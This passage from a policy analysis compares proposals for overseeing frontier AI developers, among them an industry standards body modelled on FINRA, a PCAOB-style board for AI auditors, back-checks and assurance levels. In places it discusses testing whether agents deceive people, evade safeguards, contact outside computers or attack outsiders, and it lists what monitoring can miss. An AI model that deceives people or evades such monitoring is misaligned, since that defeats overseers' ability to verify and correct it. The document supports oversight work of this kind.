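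To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of its plants without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, which would not have happened if the auditors had reported honestly.

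The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The same people behaved differently when the client could no longer dismiss them, which strongly suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives.

Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, which the regulator reserved for extreme violations. Honest reports probably would have reduced pollution much less without a regulator willing to close a plant.

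The Gujarat results give California a good reason to go beyond AB 1405. Its registration requirement, independence rules and ban on payment by result still let the developer decide who gets the next contract, and Gujarat's auditors lied under a similar arrangement. But the experiment tested assignment, pooled pay and back-checks as a package. No group of plants had assigned auditors who were paid the old way, so the experiment can't show how well assignment would work alone.

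The November report does not appear to adopt the whole package. According to Jefferson Public Radio, it proposes adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spending the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. That implies companies would still pay their auditors. Even if the state assigned the auditor and fixed the fee, a developer could pay late or dispute the bill after an unfavorable audit. A pooled fund like the one ARI proposes would prevent this.

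Back-checks could work well for AI. An auditor would keep the exact version of the model it tested, and a second laboratory would rerun a random sample of the scenarios. Suppose the auditor reported no attacks in 300 runs, but the second laboratory found five in 60. The auditor's result would suggest a true rate below 1%, and at a rate of 1%, five or more attacks in 60 runs would occur less than once in a thousand checks. Officials would have good grounds to investigate, though they would first have to rule out an innocent difference in the test conditions. The second laboratory would also need access to the model and people as skilled as the auditor's, whom California would have to recruit or borrow from CAISI or UK AISI.

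Assigning auditors is harder with so few frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor could treat each one as a routine job. With about five developers and perhaps three capable IVOs, the auditors and developers would soon all know each other. An IVO might also sell a developer voluntary tests outside the state's scheme, and it could lose that business by being strict in an assigned audit. California would have to restrict such contracts or make IVOs disclose them.

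Assigning each type of risk separately would spread the work more widely. With five developers, four types of risk and two assessments a year, officials would have 40 assignments to distribute instead of ten. An IVO that specialised in biology would not have to audit cybersecurity, and officials would have more results to compare when they suspected leniency. But each new assessor would have to learn the developer's systems, and more people would have access to its secrets.

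The auditors' task was also different in Gujarat, where they compared a chimney reading with a limit the government had already set, 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre. The experiment shows how to get auditors to report honestly whether a plant exceeds that limit. For most dangers of frontier AI, California would first have to choose a limit and a way to measure it. Without these, an assigned auditor would have to apply its own criteria or the developer's.

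## A standards body founded by AI companies, on the model of Wall Street's self-regulator

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that AI companies pay for a new American body to write criteria for frontier models and test models against them. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization. FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokers and is funded by them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI without government supervision.

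### What Hassabis proposed

Under the plan in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". It could apply the thresholds to foreign models and to open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The thresholds would be based on what a model can do, whereas the EU's is based on the amount of computing used to train it.

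The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that bear on national security. Hassabis wants the tests to cover what a model can do in cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous fields, and whether an agent tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. He also wants process standards, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable to people. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write secret tests of its own, so that nobody could train a model to do well on them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

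Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in President Trump's June executive order. Once the protocol proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis thinks this step "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and doesn't say who would judge the protocol or on what evidence. A company that disliked the tests could argue for years that they were not robust yet. Kahn (2026) reports in a Fortune column, *A FINRA for AI?*, that Yoshua Bengio wants a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

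A developer can easily opt out of a voluntary scheme. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Hassabis does not say what result would make a model fail a test. The standards body would presumably set that limit and measure models against it, and in the compulsory stage its verdict would determine whether a company could sell its product. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that most of the board should be independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats. Such a board could tell a good test from a bad one, but technical expertise would not settle where to set the limit.

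The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, as did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks has generally opposed technology regulation but, Kahn reports, thought this better than direct government regulation. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* identifies the plan's treatment of China as its clearest gap, because Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. In the compulsory stage, the United States could stop a Chinese company from selling an untested model to Americans, but it could hardly stop the company from publishing weights that Americans could download.

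### How the government's part fell away

By 20 July, days later, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea and that the SEC would oversee the new body.

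Officials then drafted an executive order. It called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make the most advanced models, according to two unnamed people who had seen a draft and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accounts of why it stalled also come from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since Huang advises Trump informally.

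The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. That condition favoured the plan's opponents, because Meta could prevent a consensus by continuing to disagree. The three companies went ahead without consensus.

An executive order could not have given the new body FINRA's powers anyway. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also has this authority and supervises a similar body for futures traders. Both agencies' authority covers only financial businesses, so Congress would have to pass a law before either could approve binding rules for AI models.

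### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports. Nearly everything else about the plan comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which was published nine days later and cites people familiar with the matter. Other outlets repeated the report, but Stan writes that her publication had not verified it.

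According to these sources, the companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) relays four intended tasks:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
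- define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice;
- set qualifications for the independent auditors of models and developers.

SAFA could do a lot of good by defining the commitments. For example, it could replace the vague "many" in OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks with a number that applied to every member. Having SAFA set the auditors' qualifications is more troubling, because the companies would help decide who may audit them. American accountants had a similar power over the auditing of public companies until 2002, when Congress gave it to an oversight board under the SEC.

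The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members want it to run additional evaluations because they think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, a reasonable concern given CAISI's small budget. But nobody has settled how the two would divide the work or whose result would count if they disagreed, as UK AISI and OpenAI did over GPT-6 Astra. CAISI also depends on voluntary access, so a developer could give SAFA the time and model versions it would otherwise have given the government.

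The field is small, and some of the people under discussion would have overlapping roles. The group reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes would be advising on criteria that her own organisation might apply, and Christiano would have ties to the government's tester, a developer and the body writing that developer's standards. According to 李, the group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

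As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched. In November, its founders OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which they promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Google did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Executives from all three companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Companies can agree on this quickly because it does not commit any of them to a particular share, but agreeing on a failure rate will be harder. Hassabis, who gave up running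 Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, said he would spend more time on policy.

### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their members under SEC oversight. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main such association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

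The firms pay for this through fees based on their income, staff and trading, which bring in more than $1 billion a year. FINRA can stay independent of any one firm because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to it, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't withhold its fees and carry on trading. FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing any one of them would rarely threaten its survival. If three AI companies shared SAFA's costs equally, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

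Public governors, who have no significant ties to the securities business, must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the biggest banks do not choose them all.

A new rule normally needs the SEC's approval as well as the board's. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then has 45 days to approve it, reject it or review it further. The SEC can extend the process to at most 240 days. It must consider whether the rule protects investors and whether it burdens competition more than necessary. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative, remove FINRA's officers for serious failures, or revoke FINRA's registration.

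A firm accused of breaking a rule gets a hearing before a FINRA panel and can appeal to a council within FINRA. It can then appeal to the SEC, which examines the case afresh and may cancel or reduce the penalty. After that, it can appeal to a federal appeals court.

SAFA, as its founders reportedly plan it, would lack several of these checks, and others remain undecided.

| Check | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
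|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most brokers | Voluntary, on terms not yet decided |
| Funding | Fees that a firm can escape only by leaving the business | Not announced |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Not announced |
| New rules | Public comment, then approval by the SEC | No government approval |
| Lax or missing rules | The SEC can change them | No agency can change them |
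| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | An internal council, the SEC, then a court | No agency to appeal to |
| Failure of the body itself | The SEC can remove officers or revoke its registration | Left to the founders |

Hassabis's original plan would restore some of these checks through federal oversight and a board with an independent majority. But he does not describe how the government would approve the body's tests or how a developer could appeal.

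Even with its checks, FINRA has many critics. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it over investors, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are too low. Bennett says some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but it didn't label any in the first year. A consulting firm that works with investors' lawyers used public records to identify at least 13 brokers that it thought deserved the label.

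### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* and the limit on private enforcement

The American constitution gives executive power to the president and the officials under him, but courts have long allowed private bodies to help a federal agency regulate if the agency remains in charge. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle to FINRA in November 2024.

Alpine, a small brokerage firm in Utah, began charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that it had charged unreasonable fees and misused customers' money. The panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop the misconduct immediately. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating that order thousands of times and started a faster proceeding, in which an expulsion would take effect immediately. Alpine could have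 appealed to the SEC afterwards, but by then it would probably have been out of business.

The court held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. It blocked any expulsion until then but let FINRA continue the hearing. One judge would have stopped the hearing too. The ruling was preliminary. It did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional, and it left FINRA free to investigate, hold hearings and propose penalties.

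SAFA would not face this limit while it remained private, because the government would have delegated no power to it. Its members could agree by contract to expel a company that broke the rules, but that company could still sell its models. The difficulty would arise in Hassabis's compulsory stage, if federal law barred any model that failed SAFA's test. Its decision could then ruin a developer with only one product. The Alpine ruling suggests that a government agency would have to be able to review that decision before it did irreversible harm. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling from expelling an existing firm to refusing a new model, particularly for a company as large as Google, which would survive the delay.

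Requiring the agency to review a verdict before it takes effect is unsafe if the developer can release the model during the review. Congress could avoid this by requiring an official to decide within a day or two whether to adopt the verdict as a temporary government order, with a full review to follow. The private body would contribute its knowledge of the model, and the official would be responsible for stopping the release. The official would need some technical staff to evaluate verdicts rather than approve them automatically.

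### Separate money for specifications, tools and evaluations

Soon after Hassabis published his plan, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). It accepts that a body like FINRA that reports to the SEC could be reasonable, but proposes dividing the body's work among separate organisations with separate sources of money. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know two of the agencies that such a body would have to work with.

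One organisation, free from the influence of AI companies' money, would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry money would instead pay for shared testing infrastructure, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain for every evaluator. Institutions with a record of serving the public would be responsible for the evaluations. The proposal is to pair RAND, which can do classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology to coordinate evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

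Under this division, the specification writers for the invented criterion on unrequested attacks would decide that an automated reply never counts as permission and that the upper confidence bound must not exceed 3%. Engineers, partly on the companies' payroll, would build the simulator that runs the 300 scenarios and records the transcripts. An independent evaluator would then test a particular model in it. OpenAI could pay for a better simulator without gaining a say in whether the limit was 3% or 10%.

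This division is attractive because writing specifications is much cheaper than large-scale testing. If the specification body employed 30 specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each per year, it would need $12 million a year, slightly more than Congress now gives CAISI. A government or several charities could fund that, although the charities would also need to be checked for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's foundation, for instance, would not be a neutral source because most of its wealth is in OpenAI.

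Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer sign a single agreement, lasting several years, that covered both its financial contribution and access to its models, including those that only its own staff use. The developer could not keep paying while quietly withdrawing access. Because some findings would be too dangerous to publish, they propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. Officials with security clearance could use intelligence to improve the tests but would not write them.

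Besides money, influence can come from building the simulator, because its design affects which behaviour an evaluator can detect. If the simulator does not record an agent's attempts to contact outside computers, evaluators cannot use it to audit a specification about such attempts. The specification writers would therefore need the right to inspect the simulator and demand changes. They would also need to learn from the companies' engineers without depending on those companies for their next job, so the plan includes a career path for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest.

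The plan is least specific about authority. Neutral funding would make it harder to buy influence over the specification writers, but it would not give them a mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. This would broaden the debate, but voters still could not remove anyone for choosing a bad limit. Nguyen and colleagues also think the science is too immature for confident verdicts on individual models, so they would begin by certifying processes and continuous monitoring. As a result, the early specifications would contain fewer numerical limits to dispute.

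### What the companies know and how fast they could write it

Developers know some things that outsiders cannot easily learn. Their staff see how agents behave over billions of runs, learn about failed safeguards before anyone else, and know which logs a system can produce. An official who required a developer to preserve "all relevant data" might receive a useless mass of files, while an engineer could specify the ten fields an investigator would need. The companies could help improve a common incident form, or a single definition of cheating to replace the different ones METR and UK AISI use, and would have little opportunity to weaken safety in doing so.

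SAFA could also start sooner because it needs no statute, whereas Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the autumn. International standards bodies are too slow to be a good substitute. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, concludes that the traditional bodies should concentrate on well-established issues and develop partners to handle technical questions at the leading edge. An industry body could be one such partner. The interviewees also said that traditional bodies struggle with questions of value, and a body of AI companies has even less standing to settle those.

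Speed would matter less if members could delay awkward decisions. Suppose the three founders' best models attack outsiders in 1%, 4% and 8% of test runs. If SAFA required unanimous agreement, the company at 8% would probably block any limit below 8%. A majority vote might set the limit at 4%, but the company at 8% could then leave. A founder might still accept a stricter limit if it expected to improve its model soon, or if it feared that a disaster at one company would bring harsh laws for all. Fear of such laws helps to explain why the companies want a standards body, but it is strongest after an incident has frightened the public, and it may fade before the rules are finished.

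A self-regulator can be too heavily influenced by the firms it polices. In the 1990s, the brokers' association that later became part of FINRA ran the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that the dealers almost never quoted certain fractions of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers and that they had too much influence over it. The SEC censured the association, which had to spend $100 million on better enforcement and give the public more seats on its boards.

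Outsiders found the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC could force a remedy because it supervised the association. If SAFA kept test results confidential and had no supervisor, outsiders would lack the data to find a similar problem, and no supervisor could force a remedy. SAFA could partly compensate by publishing its drafts, the votes on them, and enough data for other researchers to check whether the limits were too lax.

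Competition between the founders might also help. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's commercial models for flaws. A rival has the skill to find a weakness and a reason to look for it. Two companies that test each other repeatedly might also learn to be lenient, but a third evaluator could expose this by finding flaws that both had missed.

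### Excluded rivals and antitrust law

A standard can also be too strict for companies that did not write it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but eNCA quotes him as saying the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate".

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that exempting models below the frontier avoids this accusation. The exemption protects small companies from the cost of testing, but a company loses it once its model is good enough to compete with the founders' best, so the rules would still apply to any serious challenger. Meta and many developers of open models could also have to meet rules they had no part in writing. 李 reports that SAFA does not expect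 to include them in its first evaluations, although they could fall under its standards later.

Open models are the hardest case because some safety rules favour closed models for good reasons. If SAFA required every developer to be able to switch off a model within an hour of discovering that it was dangerous, OpenAI could comply by closing access to its servers. A developer that had published the model's weights could not comply, because it would have no control over the copies. The rule would address a real danger but also remove a group of competitors. The founders' commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to decide whether the danger justifies the rule, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. Under ARI's plan, a regulator would make that decision using evidence from the industry. Under FINRA's system, the industry would propose the rule, and the SEC would have to consider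 its effect on competition before approving it.

In September Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, which he said could look like "moat digging".

Competitors may lawfully write technical standards together. A 2004 law gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust liability if they have open, balanced procedures and an appeals process, but it does not extend that protection to the companies taking part. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390.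 In 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their actions, even though many local governments adopt the code as law.

SAFA's founders would therefore run little risk by agreeing on a form for reporting incidents. They would run much more if they wrote, without strong evidence that safety required it, a standard that open models could not meet. Agreeing to delay new models would be riskier still, because competitors would be limiting what they offered customers. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate this kind of slowdown.

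Government supervision would reduce the legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing or an explanation. The Court stressed that the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court held that antitrust law did not apply where the SEC closely supervised what a self-regulator's members did. Congress could give an agency similar authority over SAFA and require it to approve any standard that kept a model off the market or slowed its release. Until then, the companies would have to argue in court that a slowdown they had agreed on served the public and not just their own businesses.

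## An oversight board for the auditors themselves

SAFA's founders reportedly want it both to define what developers' safety commitments require and to set qualifications for the auditors who check them. American financial regulation gives these two jobs to different bodies. "The model attacks outsiders in at most 3% of runs" is a criterion for an AI system, whereas "the auditor must choose the scenarios itself and keep every transcript" is a standard for auditors. Without criteria, even auditors who followed good standards would have nothing to compare their evidence with.

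### Accounting standards, auditing standards and supervision

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting standards that American public companies must follow in their financial reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, writes the auditing standards that accounting firms must follow when they check those reports. It also inspects the firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC supervises both boards and can overrule either.

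Under FASB's standards, a software company that sells a three-year subscription for $3 million would normally count about $1 million as revenue in the first year. Under the PCAOB's standards, the company's auditor needs evidence for that figure, such as the signed contract. If the company reports the full $3 million and the auditor approves it without reading the contract, the company has broken an accounting standard and the auditor has broken an auditing standard. A PCAOB inspector can establish the auditor's failure without deciding whether FASB's rule is good.

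| Task | US financial reporting | Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria for companies | FASB | Mostly developers, in their own frameworks |
| Write standards for auditors | PCAOB | No federal body |
| Inspect the auditors' work | PCAOB | No one; California plans a registry |
| Supervise the standard-setters | SEC | No one |

### Why Congress created the PCAOB

Until 2002 the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed each other. In December 2001 Enron, an energy trader that had hidden large debts in partnerships, went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review.

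Enron exposed weaknesses in both kinds of standard. Accounting guidance let a company keep certain partnerships' debts off its books if, among other conditions, outside investors had put in equity worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Auditors could easily check that number, but it was a poor guide to who would bear the losses, and companies set up partnerships with just enough outside money to pass. One of Enron's partnerships, Chewco, had less than 3%, and Enron's auditor, Andersen, did not catch it in time. In 2003, FASB replaced the test with one based on who bears most of the risk. Congress had already created the PCAOB to oversee auditors, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

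The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be certified accountants. Most of the board's money comes from accounting support fees (Ho, 2025, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule*), which public companies and brokers pay. These fees helped bring the board about $376 million in revenue in 2025, according to Accounting Today. An accounting firm that resents an inspection therefore can't cut the inspectors' budget, whereas FINRA depends on fees from the firms it regulates. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year, so the board is much less independent of the government than of the firms.

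### Who can remove the overseers

Congress originally let the SEC remove the PCAOB's members only for good cause, such as a wilful abuse of authority. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm whose audits the board had criticised, challenged this restriction with an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund.

In Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the challengers. The SEC could remove board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. A president who thought a board member was doing a bad job therefore could not dismiss the member, or dismiss the commissioners merely for refusing to do so. The majority held that these two layers of protection left the president unable to supervise people who exercise executive power. It struck down the members' protection and left the rest of the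 board's structure in place, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will.

Congress could create a similar board for AI auditors, but this rule would apply even if the board were called a private nonprofit. If the board could fine auditors or end their careers under federal law, the president would need some way to control it and could use that control to weaken it.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC within a year, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision changed policy rather than the budget, so it would have needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The Senate dropped the provision.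 Erica Williams, then the board's chair, had argued that nobody could simply "cut and paste" its work into the SEC.

The SEC then weakened the board without the open vote in Congress that a merger would have required. It replaced all but one of the members, cut the budget and made the board reduce its staff substantially.

### What the inspection results can prove

PCAOB inspectors select most audits by risk and some at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion. If it didn't, the audit is deficient, though the company's accounts may still be correct. Across all inspected firms, the share of inspected audits that were deficient rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate among all audits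 is probably lower.

The four largest firms have done better, and their results improved in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a combined deficiency rate of 8%, down from 20% the year before. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm credited to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had deficiencies in about a third of their inspected audits.

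George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved that much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%. He puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, but a change in how inspectors chose audits or in what the board counted as a deficiency could still explain it.

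Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the PCAOB, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings inspectors had proposed. A firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to object, and the law keeps the exchange confidential. In 2025 all four firms' reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, and EY's came last. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, and nothing he cites proves that anyone interfered. But the secrecy prevents the PCAOB from clearing itself. An AI oversight board could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many the board removed. These counts would not reveal any developer's secrets.

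Even these statistics may become less informative. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the new PCAOB leadership plans to look at each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. A good system should prevent more errors than an inspector can find by sampling, but outsiders will find it much harder to compare favourable descriptions of firms' cultures than figures such as 5% and 28%.

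### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a PCAOB for AI as part of a plan for auditing frontier developers. Private auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare the developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the plan.

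The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level does not mean the developer is safe, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can use | What could still escape the auditor | Cost | Feasible |
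|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months of work; partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
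| 3, high | Several years of work; full access to every model; authority to examine any process or decision | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

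UK AISI had roughly level 1 access when it tested GPT-6 Astra. At level 2, auditors would also rerun some of the developer's own evaluations and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think level 4 may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

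Cost shouldn't prevent the most advanced developers from moving up the levels. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue. It is harder to find enough experts and to give them access to a developer's most valuable secrets without leaks.

The higher levels also cover more of the company, because an auditor who judges one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while employees use a more capable model without them. A model that has behaved well may later get a tool that lets it send emails. Two safe components may become dangerous when connected, and thieves who steal a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as models.

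### Checking an audit by repeating it

The proposed overseer would be a nonprofit that sets standards for AI auditors, accredits them and inspects their work. It could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation or refer serious violations to the authorities. A government would give final approval to its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the civil service. To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues want diverse funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

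They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the board. This would make its standards more credible abroad, but under Free Enterprise Fund, American courts would probably not let a board exercise federal power if foreign governments could choose its members and keep them in office against the president's wishes. The board might instead have to recommend standards and penalties for each country's regulator to adopt.

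One way to inspect an auditor is to have a second auditor with equivalent access repeat the audit. This would extend the back-checks used in Gujarat from single measurements to whole audits. PCAOB inspectors mostly read an auditor's files and question its staff, partly because they can't go back and count last year's warehouse stock. The tests in an AI audit are easier to repeat, as long as someone has kept the model. If five developers each had two level 2 audits a year, at $1 million per audit, repeating one audit in five would cost about $2 million a year.

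If a repeated audit reaches a different verdict, the cause may be an unclear criterion rather than a bad auditor. For example, two careful auditors could disagree about what "many" means in OpenAI's "Critical" level. The overseer should investigate an auditor whose verdicts regularly differ from those of everyone who repeats its work. If many competent auditors disagree about the same criterion, whoever wrote it should revise it.

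The overseer would have to keep secret which audits it planned to check. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised some of the files beforehand. Some of those involved were former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. An AI auditor with the same warning could reread its transcripts and correct its mistakes before the second auditor arrived, and the overseer would then overestimate the quality of the auditor's ordinary work.

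### What the auditors would audit against

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful safety standards to compare companies against, and that nobody has yet written detailed enough criteria for frontier AI. They list regulations, international standards, industry practice and the developer's own commitments as possible sources, with experts adding criteria where these fall short. But they do not recommend who should choose among these sources, and they mention the idea behind regulatory markets without endorsing it.

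In the meantime, much of the choice would fall to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria for success or failure instead of just confirming the developer's preferred tests. They also recommend that auditors record these choices before seeing the results. This would prevent an auditor from raising the permitted attack rate from 3% to 10% after a model scored 5%, but not from choosing 10% at the start.

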